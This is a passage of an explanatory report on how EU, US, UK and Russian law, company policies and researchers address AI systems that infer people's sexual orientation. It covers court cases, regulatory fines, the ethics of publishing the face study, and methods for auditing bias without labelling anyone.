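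The Act's definition also excludes categorisation that is an inseparable part of another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The Commission's examples include a filter that lets shoppers see a product on their own face. Categorising people to target advertisements does not qualify. A separate exemption covers AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so the ban would not stop a European university from repeating the face studies. Privacy law would still apply.

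**A model that reads posts.** The same employer could paste an applicant's posts into a chatbot and ask whether the writer is gay. The ban would not apply, because the posts are not biometric data. If the employer added photographs, the ban might apply, but an investigator would struggle to show whether the answer came from the applicant's face or from a caption.

The AI Act classifies recruitment software as "high-risk", so its developers and users will have to meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. However, amendments in force since July 2026 have postponed deadlines in the Act (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

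An auditor might use a face classifier to estimate which job applicants are gay, then check whether hiring software treats them worse. The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", and the Commission says developers may label such data to stop recruitment software from disadvantaging some ethnic groups. This suggests the audit might be legal.

But the Act's explanation of the exception, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 30*, gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. Those are visible in the image, whereas orientation has to be inferred, which the ban forbids. The ban does not cover systems that analyse a group without categorising anyone in it, but an auditor who reported only averages would still be using a system that scores each applicant first. An auditor who asked volunteers to state their orientation would avoid the ban, because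 the labels would not come from biometric data.

### What privacy law adds

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers inferences from any kind of data. Article 9 prohibits processing data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the information. A company also needs a legal basis under Article 6, as it does for any personal data.

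Article 9 of the GDPR clearly covers a profile field where someone has entered "gay". The Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2022, in case C-184/20, that it also covers information that reveals orientation indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner, from which readers could often deduce the person's orientation.

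The court held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation falls under Article 9 of the GDPR. The article refers to data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs but data "concerning" sexual orientation, which might suggest that orientation data needs a more direct link to the trait. The court rejected this distinction because the GDPR itself defines data "concerning health" as data that reveal something about health, and because a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of giving sensitive information extra protection.

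The court did not say how strongly information must be linked to sexual orientation to count as sensitive data. A husband's name makes the deduction nearly certain, whereas liking Britney Spears only changes the probability. If everything that helps a model guess orientation were sensitive data, Article 9 would apply to most photographs, playlists and lists of friends, and many ordinary services would need explicit consent.

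Whatever the legal status of the likes fed into a model, the score it produces is a statement about a named person's orientation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, has said that inferences about sensitive traits can themselves be sensitive data.

### Is a wrong guess protected?

In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 9 of the GDPR applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. So a straight man whom a model flags as gay has the same protection as a gay man.

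A similar question arose in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. Grindr had passed users' data to advertisers and argued that using the app did not indicate a person's orientation. Norway's data protection authority rejected this argument and fined the company 65 million kroner (Datatilsynet, 2021). The Oslo District Court agreed that being a registered Grindr user is information about a person's sexual relationships or orientation, according to heise online's *Data protection*. An appeal court upheld the fine in October 2025 and also found users' consent invalid because they could not use the service without giving it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr* (2025).

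A year later the authority fined Xandr, one of the companies that had received the data. Xandr, an advertising company that Microsoft now owns, ran auctions for advertising space in Grindr. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), Xandr processed at least users' advertising identifiers, their IP addresses and the fact that they were using Grindr. Xandr had relied on Grindr to obtain consent, but the authority held that each company involved must check for itself that the consent is valid.

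This is the kind of advertising data that the Catholic group in Denver bought. The Norwegian decision shows that European law can be enforced against the intermediaries in that trade, but slowly. The authority received complaints in January 2020 and issued the fine in October 2026, according to *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026). Xandr deleted relevant records while it knew it was under investigation, and it can still appeal.

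### What being publicly out permits

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned at a public panel discussion that he was gay. He was there to criticise Facebook's use of personal data. He had not listed his orientation on his Facebook profile, but he received advertisements aimed at gay men and sued Facebook's parent company, Meta.

In *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024), case C-446/21, the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that Schrems may have manifestly made his orientation public by mentioning it, according to the passage of the judgment quoted by datenrecht.ch. But the court held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, such as data from outside websites and apps, to personalise advertisements. Athanasios Rantos, one of the court's advisers, had reached the same view that April, according to Euronews (2024).

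The ruling matters for people who are out in one setting but not another. A man's public statement about his orientation does not permit a company to search his browsing history or infer his orientation again from what he watches. The court also held that a social network may not use all the personal data it collects for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. These limits also protect people who have never publicly stated their orientation, because models work best with long and varied records.

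The ruling does not settle whether developers may train a classifier on public dating profiles. A user who writes on an open web page that he is looking for men may have made that statement public in the sense of Article 9. But the trained model would produce new orientation data about people who have made no such statement, so anyone who used it on them would need a separate exception.

### Would the digital omnibus weaken this protection?

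In November 2025 the European Commission came close to proposing that inferred data lose this protection. A leaked draft of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes meant to simplify EU rules on data and AI, would have limited Article 9's protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. PYMNTS reported that the draft excluded information derived through an "intellectual operation" such as comparison or deduction. That phrase closely follows the Lithuanian judgment, whose effect the draft would have reversed.

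The law firm Gibson Dunn concluded in *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, its analysis of the draft, that inferred characteristics would no longer automatically count as sensitive. People who were not out would have lost the most, because the stronger protection would still have covered a man who wrote "gay" on his profile, but not a model's guess about a man who had told nobody.

The Commission removed the change before publishing its proposal. Anu Talus, who chaired the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

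The rest of the data package is still under negotiation. The national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and to add an Article 88bis on AI. Cornelißen explains that this article would let a company rely on its "legitimate interest", rather than consent, to process personal data when developing or running an AI system.

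Schrems's organisation, noyb, argues in *AI* (2026) that this would let AI companies use almost any personal data they can obtain. That may well be true of ordinary data, but a company that wanted to infer orientation would still need one of the exceptions in Article 9, and legitimate interest, a legal basis under Article 6, is not one of them. The larger risk is that models trained on more personal data may become better at guessing orientation, even if nobody trained them to.

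The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). It will then negotiate with the governments and the Commission, so the text could still change.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Protection depends largely on where a person lives, and state laws differ in how they treat inferences.

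| State law | What it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Inferences a business uses to profile someone, with extra rules for orientation data | Disclose them on request, and limit some uses of sensitive data if the person asks |
| Colorado Privacy Act | "Sensitive data inferences", including those about orientation | Obtain consent first, with a narrow exception |
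| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | Data revealing orientation | Collect only what is strictly necessary for a service the person requested, and never sell it |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Scans of the face and other biometric identifiers | Obtain written permission first |

Colorado's rules come closest to the European approach, because they explicitly cover inferences and require consent in advance. Consent isn't required for inferences that a company uses for an obvious purpose, doesn't share and deletes within 24 hours. In California a business can usually make the inference first, and it is up to the person to object. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see inferences even when a business drew them from public information. But people are unlikely to ask if they don't know that a business has profiled them.

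The Illinois law is the strongest of the four in one respect, because people can sue companies directly and claim at least $1,000 in damages. But it regulates face scans and doesn't specifically ban inferring orientation from them. A company that had written permission to scan employees' faces for a door lock, for example, would only have had to explain that purpose. The law may also not cover some classifiers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* that it does not cover numbers derived from a face if they can't identify anyone. A classifier built on a face-recognition network would probably still be covered, because these networks are designed to identify people, but one that produced only an orientation score might not be.

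The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has acted against companies that sell location data, treating some sales as unfair business practices. In 2024 it ordered the data broker X-Mode to stop customers from linking its data to places such as LGBTQ+ bars and service organisations. Later that year it accused another broker, Mobilewalla, of collecting data from advertising auctions and keeping it for other purposes. Such orders bind only the companies they name, though other brokers may change their practices to avoid similar action.

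A 2024 federal law also forbids data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data, including precise location, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. It would not have stopped a broker from selling the same records to a nonprofit in Colorado.

American discrimination law can apply when someone acts on an inferred orientation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay breaks the federal ban on sex discrimination at work. The same reasoning should apply if the employer learned of the person's orientation from a model, but the employee would have to discover this and prove it. Federal law doesn't protect people as clearly from discrimination by landlords or lenders.

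Most state privacy laws do not apply to government agencies such as police departments, to small businesses, or to private individuals such as a suspicious parent. Many also exempt information that people have made public, which is often what a model needs.

### Britain, and a state that is itself the threat

The United Kingdom kept Article 9 in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban. Its data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, focuses on an organisation's purpose. An organisation that processes data to infer a sensitive trait must meet the stricter rules, however uncertain the inference is. This test is clearer about weak clues than the Lithuanian ruling. A music service that recommends songs would not be handling orientation data merely because somebody could infer orientation from a playlist, but a company that ran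 a classifier on the playlist to infer orientation would be.

Russia also has a privacy law that gives special protection to information about a person's "intimate life". On paper, it restricts companies in much the same way as Article 9, but it makes exceptions for processing under legislation on security, counter-terrorism and police investigations. Since Russia's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist in 2023, the authorities have been able to treat signs of belonging to it as evidence of a crime. The exceptions then allow the state to collect the same information that companies must protect. Russian law also requires many messaging and social services to store users' communications and give them to the security services on demand.

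European law also has such exceptions. The AI Act's ban, in Article 5(1)(g), applies to police forces but not to systems used exclusively for national security. It is also limited to inferring traits and does not cover identifying people. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament restricted Pride events and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned gatherings. Matching a marcher's face to a name does not infer orientation, so the ban would not apply, even if an official later drew conclusions from the list of names. Other parts of the AI Act restrict facial recognition by police.

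### What companies forbid

AI companies' own rules cover some uses that the AI Act leaves out. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to classify people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. The ban covers inferences from posts as well as faces. Taken literally, it would also stop an auditor from inferring orientation to check for discrimination.

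Like the AI Act, Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids using biometric data to infer a list of traits that includes sexual orientation. For text, it relies on more general privacy rules. Google's policy on generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. These rules don't guarantee that models will refuse such requests, and Yan and colleagues found that models usually answer them.

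The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, as defined in Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people by their LinkedIn groups, after campaigners complained that group membership could reveal traits such as sexual orientation and the European Commission asked the company for information.

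Google's rules for personalised advertising forbid advertisers everywhere from targeting people by sexual orientation. Meta has removed such targeting options and also forbids advertisements that imply knowledge of a viewer's orientation, such as one that begins by asking whether the viewer is gay.

These rules are better at removing named categories than removing what the system has learned. An advertiser can give a platform a list of customers and ask it to find similar people. If most of the customers are gay men, the platform may find more gay men without using a category for them. A man who answers the advertisement could reveal his orientation, as with the Facebook advertisement for a nursing degree.

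### Models and people the rules do not reach

Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download and run on their own computer. Meta's rules for its Llama models forbid inferring sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so, but Meta cannot see what a downloaded copy is doing and has no practical way to withdraw it. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which places no such limits on use. A small orientation classifier is even harder to control, because someone with labelled photographs and a free face-recognition network can train one without an AI company's help.

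European law deliberately exempts private use. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, and the AI Act's duties for users do not cover personal, non-professional use. Without such exemptions, people could need a legal basis to keep an address book. But a father who pastes his son's messages into a chatbot and asks whether the boy is gay would probably break neither law, although he might break the chatbot company's rules. If he published the answer, the GDPR exemption would no longer apply, but he would already have outed his son.

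## What have researchers and advocacy groups proposed?

On 8 September 2017, GLAAD, an LGBTQ media advocacy organisation, and the Human Rights Campaign (HRC) issued a joint press release about Wang and Kosinski's face study. The groups called the study "junk science", asked Stanford to distance itself from it, and urged journalists to report its flaws. Towle (2017) reprinted much of the release in *GLAAD and HRC Denounce Study Claiming Artificial Intelligence Can Determine if You're Gay*. According to The Advocate's *'Gaydar' AI Researchers Accuse HRC, GLAAD of 'Smear Campaign'*, Wang and Kosinski accused the groups of a "smear campaign" and said that dismissing the findings endangered the people the groups were supposed to protect.

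### Can a model be both useless and dangerous?

GLAAD's chief digital officer said that "technology cannot identify someone's sexual orientation". HRC's Ashland Johnson gave the warning about a brutal regime in the same press release. Kosinski and Wang replied that these two claims contradicted each other.

Both claims can be true, because the first is about accuracy and the second is about how people use the results. A regime that trusts a worthless classifier will still arrest the people it flags. Johnson allowed for this by warning about people the regime "believed" to be gay.

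The two objections conflict on one point. The press release also said that the findings could become a weapon against gay people who live where coming out is dangerous, but the classifier would put them at greater risk than their straight neighbours only if it did better than chance on them. The conflict disappears if the first objection is narrowed to the claim that the classifier works on white people who are out on dating sites and nobody has shown that it works on anyone else. GLAAD's officer said something close to this in his next sentence, and it fits the later replications much better than the claim that the technology cannot work.

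The remedy depends on whether the danger comes from the classifier's accuracy or from people's belief in it. Evidence that the classifier fails is good news if the danger is accuracy. If the danger is belief, telling the public that the study is junk offers some protection, and an excited headline, such as The Advocate's "AI Can Tell If You're Gay From a Photo, and It's Terrifying", does harm even when it is false. Kosinski and Wang said that if they were wrong, they had only "sounded a false alarm", but an official may believe the alarm and buy the software. False reassurance can also do harm, since people might go on sharing pictures that they would otherwise have kept private.

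The press release also contained mistakes. It said the study lacked peer review, although the journal had already reviewed and accepted it. The two groups also took the 81% figure to mean that the classifier would label nearly 20% of straight men as gay. Kosinski and Wang replied that this was what they had reported, but an AUC of 0.81 does not imply that rate. One gay commentator, Alex Bollinger of LGBTQ Nation, called the groups' statement "silly" and recommended "curiosity instead of judgment", according to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*.

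GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026) warns that modern models can guess a user's orientation from behaviour and other indirect data, and asks engineers to prevent this. The warning isn't quite a reversal of GLAAD's 2017 statement, because that statement was about a study of faces.

### Should the researchers have published?

Kosinski and Wang write that their results disturbed them and that they spent a long time deciding whether to publish. They say they did so because companies and governments were already using software to infer intimate traits from faces, and the people at risk did not know. Their evidence is a handful of patents and press reports. A patent shows that somebody thought of an application, but not that it works or that anyone has used it to find gay people.

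They also say they gave abusers no advantage because they used a ready-made network, public data and standard methods. But if these tools were so easy to use, the main thing an abuser lacked may have been the knowledge that they worked well enough. Hagendorff calls this an "idea hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, meaning that the mere idea of using data in a certain way may lead someone to try it.

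Bostrom's broader term, "information hazard", covers the risks of spreading true information, so it excludes false results, though these could still get people hurt. Critics who call the study junk and also want it suppressed therefore need a different argument, based on what people will do if they believe the study.

After the outcry, the American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, reviewed documents to confirm that an institutional review board, a committee that approves research on people, had vetted the study. It made this extra check because the photographs were sensitive, and the study passed in September 2017. But these boards mainly protect the people being studied, and under US federal rules they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks. The check therefore could not settle whether the findings might endanger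 gay people elsewhere. Greggor Mattson, the sociologist who later wrote about the study with Gelman and Simpson, accused the researchers of "stunning tone-deafness" in their discussion of ethics.

Hagendorff wants someone to examine that wider risk before publication. He suggests considering how much harm the knowledge could do and how soon, how easily people could obtain it, how much skill they would need, and whether anyone would notice the misuse. The face study raises concern on the last two points, since the method is simple and a person on a list cannot know how their name got there. An editor could then reject such a paper, delay it or publish it in stages.

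Delaying disclosure works well in computer security, where researchers often keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. It would help less here because nobody can issue a similar fix to stop models from analyzing people's faces. Hagendorff concludes that where no such fix exists, researchers should in some areas refrain from doing the work or from publishing it. He acknowledges that scientists might play down risks to get their papers accepted, that some research might continue in secret, and that other researchers could not check unpublished results. Authors can also bypass a journal by posting a paper online first, as Wang and Kosinski did.

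The most restrictive option is for scientists to agree not to pursue a line of research at all, which the philosopher Seumas Miller calls "collective scientific ignorance". Hagendorff would apply it only to narrow applications, because general machine learning methods have too many good uses. He says that even then it restricts scientific freedom.

A common reply is that if one team holds back, another will do the work anyway. Hagendorff answers that this is only a probability, and that restraint spreads because people imitate good behaviour. He supports the second point with studies including one on households buying solar panels and one on sustainable diets, which are weak evidence about scientists. In this case, the chance that another team would do the work was probably high. Two MIT students had inferred orientation from Facebook friendships for a class project ten years earlier, and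 Leuner repeated the face study for a master's thesis.

Hagendorff also gives an argument for publication. Scientists may have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous technique that intelligence agencies may already have, because society can prepare only for threats it knows about. Kosinski and Wang's own defence is similar. This argument justifies announcing the danger, but not necessarily releasing everything needed to reproduce the technique. Hagendorff describes a scale of disclosure that runs from a bare idea through a detailed paper, training data and source code to a finished product, and researchers can stop at any point on it.

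### Banning the technology

On 7 April 2021, the digital rights organisation Access Now launched a petition for a European ban on "automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation", according to its *Automated Gender Recognition* page. The European Commission published its draft AI Act two weeks later. Access Now's partners in the petition included the LGBT+ campaign group All Out, the anti-surveillance coalition Reclaim Your Face and the researcher Os Keyes, according to FairPlanet's *EU prompted to ban automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation*.

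The petition asked lawmakers to stop public bodies and companies from inferring either trait from a person's name, appearance, voice or way of moving. Access Now gave both reasons from the 2017 dispute, that the technology is "scientifically flawed" and that it puts lives at risk. It also hoped a European ban would keep such tools from being exported.

Leufer, in *Computers are binary, people are not*, made the case at greater length for Access Now. He dismisses Kosinski's classifier as "scientific rubbish" but still treats the attempt to build such systems as a threat. He adds that greater accuracy would be unlikely to make gender recognition software less harmful to trans and non-binary people, because the software takes away their chance to say who they are. The same reasoning can apply to orientation, since a correct guess also overrides a person's decision about whom to tell. This is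 the most secure basis for a ban because it does not depend on how well the software works, so no later experiment could undermine it.

The campaign had better evidence about software that detects gender than about software that detects orientation. Leufer describes advertising screens in the São Paulo metro that supposedly detected passengers' gender, and a women-only app, Giggle, that required a selfie and used face recognition to estimate whether the user was female. He gives no comparable example of orientation software in use. The petition claims that governments and companies increasingly use "this technology" without distinguishing between the two.

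The AI Act's ban covers inferring sexual orientation from biometric data, which is part of what the campaign wanted. It doesn't list gender or cover inferences from a name. More than four years after the petition, Global Voices' *Built for all?* (2025) still called for a strict prohibition on gender detection.

Kosinski and Wang object to relying on the law mainly because it can restrain Facebook, Google and American intelligence agencies, but not hackers, foreign spies or small companies with little to lose. A ban can still prevent a legal market from developing. An employer is much less likely to use an orientation classifier if no reputable company may sell one.

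### Making companies and governments responsible

In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang wanted to move the burden of protection from users to companies and governments. GLAAD has since said that companies should not collect, infer or keep information about orientation unless the user has actively opted in. It also said users should be able to see what a company holds about them, challenge wrong inferences and delete what they don't want stored.

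A woman who uses the right to challenge an inference by telling a company that she is not a lesbian has given it a declared label. A lesbian who doesn't want the company to know must either lie or leave the guess in place. Deleting the inference avoids both problems.

In *The right to come out includes the right not to*, De Jesus (2026) shows how information that could reveal someone's orientation builds up without anyone asking about it. An employee signs up for a Pride event at work. An outside company handles the registration, somebody posts photographs on LinkedIn, and the list of attendees stays on a shared drive. Years later, an AI tool may connect these records. De Jesus wants organisations to ask what others could infer from their data, who can see it and how long they keep it. How long they keep it may matter most, because no tool can connect a list that the organisation has deleted.

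Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) notes that a small group of models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic now supports a much larger number of apps. If these companies kept their models from guessing people's orientation, many products built on them would not guess it either. Someone with a downloaded model could still ignore the restriction.

Giving governments more responsibility is riskier, because in many countries the government is the main threat. A regulator with the power to inspect a company's data could also demand a list of people inferred to be gay or bisexual. GLAAD supports regulation but asks American lawmakers to consider recent federal actions against LGBTQ people when they design it.

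### Withholding labelled data

A conventional classifier needs examples from people who have declared their orientation, so researchers could make misuse harder by guarding those examples. Leuner did this by refusing to say which dating sites his photographs came from. Hagendorff suggests that researchers share sensitive data and code of any kind only with people they trust, for an agreed purpose, and after removing details the recipient doesn't need.

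Withholding data and code makes mistakes harder to find. Wang and Kosinski released anonymised data and code, which two outsiders used to discover that the published numbers did not match. Nobody can check Leuner's results in the same way, for example to see whether his classifier was detecting websites instead of orientation.

Restrictions on shared data also offer limited protection, because anyone who can collect public dating profiles can assemble a new set of labels, and large language models will guess a person's orientation without one. The restrictions would mostly stop people with little skill or patience. These could include many of the relatives and employers who might misuse a classifier, but they are also the people most likely to use a chatbot instead.

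For finished models, Hagendorff describes central access, in which the developer keeps the model and lets approved users send it requests. The developer can then limit how many requests each person makes and forbid certain uses. The drawback, he says, is that a few organisations would gain a great deal of power.

### Audits by queer communities

Queer in AI, a group for queer people who work on artificial intelligence, has tried asking the people at risk to look for harms. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe a 90-minute workshop that it held at the EurIPS conference in 2025. Sixteen queer attendees split into four groups, and each group examined one kind of system:

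- a mental health chatbot for queer young people
- a free chatbot that chooses advertisements using what people tell it
- a filter that removes sexually explicit images
- the work of labelling hateful posts to train such filters

The groups sorted harms into four types, using a scheme designed for risks to children online. "Content" covers what a system produces, "conduct" the behaviour it encourages, "contact" the connections it creates or breaks, and "contract" the terms people must accept. They used a worksheet with questions about each stage of development, such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" In all four cases, participants traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data.

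None of the groups looked at an orientation classifier. The closest case was the chatbot with advertisements. Participants pointed out that someone may describe coming out in what feels like a private conversation, and the company can then use this to target them.

The same questions could have been useful before the face study. One is whose data a system includes, and the study used data from white users of an American dating site who were openly gay or straight. Critics raised this after publication, when the researchers could no longer change the study.

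The workshop is weak evidence that such audits find things other methods miss, as Pranav and colleagues acknowledge. They did not compare it with a technical audit of the same systems. All the participants had technical backgrounds in AI, each group had only 30 minutes for its analysis, and the shared worksheet may have led the groups to similar conclusions. A discussion also can't measure how often a model is wrong. Companies can ignore the findings, which is one reason GLAAD wants them to give outside researchers access to data, involve them early and pay them.

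### Kosinski's case for tolerance

Kosinski and Wang hope that their work will improve privacy rules, but they do not expect any law or technology to protect everyone's privacy. People can steal data or move it across borders, most users want some of their posts to be public, and few would cover their faces around other people. They conclude that gay people's safety depends on human rights and on tolerant societies and governments, and that the "post-privacy world" needs people who are "radically intolerant of intolerance". They add that even if privacy could survive, a world in which losing it did no harm would be better.

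The last point is hard to dispute, but imperfect privacy can still protect people. Kosinski's own paper on Facebook likes helps to show this, if it did persuade Facebook to stop making likes public by default. It was still possible to obtain people's likes after that change, but most strangers no longer could.

Another difficulty is that some people need protection now, such as a man in Niger, which criminalised homosexuality in 2026. Hagendorff says the hope for a tolerant post-privacy society "may sound naïve" given political trends. People in tolerant countries also have a reason to care about privacy, because a photograph or list of likes they share under one government can still exist under a less tolerant one.

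Tolerance would not give people back control over who knows their sexual orientation. De Jesus describes someone who is happy to attend a Pride event at work but does not want an outside company to keep their picture indefinitely. That person may have nothing to fear from colleagues and still want to decide whom to tell.

### Checking for bias without knowing who is gay

Stopping companies from recording or guessing orientation makes it harder to find out whether their software treats gay people worse, since an auditor needs at least a rough idea of who is gay. In its report, GLAAD tells companies to monitor AI systems for discrimination, but also to ensure that models never guess users' identities.

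Asking people their sexual orientation is the obvious solution, but many will not answer, and even fewer will if their answers are handled carelessly. *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* (2026), published by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that after Grindr shared its users' HIV status with analytics companies, the number of users who disclosed their status fell dramatically. Partnership on AI has published guidelines on collecting such data that call for involving the affected communities in deciding how companies use it.

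Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, argue in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021) that most work on fairness takes for granted that the records include the characteristic being studied. They say orientation is often missing because nobody thought to ask about it, because asking would be illegal or unsafe, or because it cannot be measured, since it changes over time and between settings. They add that data from people who volunteer their orientation may cover only a fraction of the community, and that using stand-ins for orientation, such as hobbies, may build stereotypes into fairness tests.

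They point to several methods that need no group labels:

Developers normally train a model to make as few errors as possible on average, which can hide a high error rate for a small group. Researchers have proposed focusing on the people the model serves worst. In a simplified version of this approach, the developer minimises the average error among the 4% of people with the highest error, whoever they are. If gay people make up at least 4% of the total, their average error can't be higher than the average for that worst-served 4%.

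**Reweighting** uses a second model to search for groups of people for whom the first performs poorly and give them more weight in training. This helps only groups that the second model can identify from the available data.

**Individual fairness** requires the system to treat similar people similarly. Somebody has to define "similar" without knowing who belongs to which group, for example by comparing applicants' qualifications.

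The first two methods have a serious weakness in hiring, because they count a prediction as an error only when it differs from a past decision. If a program copies managers' old prejudice against applicants who seemed gay, that doesn't count as an error, so neither method will correct it. None of the three methods measures how much discrimination there was to begin with.

LinkedIn has built a system that does measure it, for race and ethnicity. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, explain how two teams inside the company compare how its ranking software treats different groups without giving any member a racial label:

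1. One team estimates the probability that each American member belongs to each of six groups, from the member's surname and location. It combines these estimates with answers from the roughly 6% of members who have stated their race or ethnicity, after randomly changing some of the answers.
2. Both teams encrypt their lists of members in a way that lets them match records without reading each other's lists.
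3. The second team supplies encrypted results from the ranking software. The first team multiplies them by the probabilities and adds them up without decrypting them, so a member with a 0.7 probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a person in it.
4. The second team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes the data about individuals.

The company had first tried to use only the 6% who chose to answer, with a statistical correction for self-selection. This method identified the direction of the bias correctly but did not reliably estimate its size. The same problem would affect any attempt to measure discrimination against gay people using data only from those who are out.

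The first step has no equivalent for orientation, since no census table shows how orientation varies with surname. A company would need a model that guessed orientation from something else, such as likes or photographs. Encryption could stop the company from keeping the guesses in a database, but the company would still have a working classifier. If it had trained the classifier on people who were out, the audit would mainly show how the software treats people who resemble them.

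The random changes could work without any such model. In the method that Osoba and colleagues use, the chance of keeping a true answer is *e*^ε / (*e*^ε + *k* − 1), where *k* is the number of categories and a smaller ε means more privacy. With two categories and *e*^ε = 3, the chance is 75%. Here is what would happen to 10,000 invented volunteers, 4% of them gay:

| | Recorded as gay | Recorded as straight |
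|---|---|---|
| Gay | 300 | 100 |
| Straight | 2,400 | 7,200 |

Only 11% of the people recorded as gay are gay, so a stolen copy of the file would reveal little about anyone in it. But altering the answers also hides most of the discrimination. If a hiring program shortlists 20% of the gay volunteers and 30% of the straight ones, it will shortlist 28.9% of those recorded as gay and 29.9% of those recorded as straight. The gap shrinks from ten points to one, which could easily arise by chance in a sample of this size. An auditor would need about 25 times as many volunteers to be as sure of the gap as with unaltered answers.

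Testers can avoid using real people's data by sending the program pairs of invented applications that are identical except for one item, such as membership of an LGBTQ student society, and comparing the scores. Tomasev and colleagues cite research that did this with human graders, who gave significantly lower scores to CVs containing items associated with being queer. GLAAD also recommends "inclusive simulation tests" for AI agents that screen job candidates or loan applications.

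Such a test exposes nobody, but it detects only bias against the signs that the testers include. A program might ignore the student society and still mark down an applicant for subtler signs in a photograph or a list of hobbies. Testers could add those signs to the invented applications, but they would have to decide what a gay applicant looks like and could easily fall back on stereotypes.
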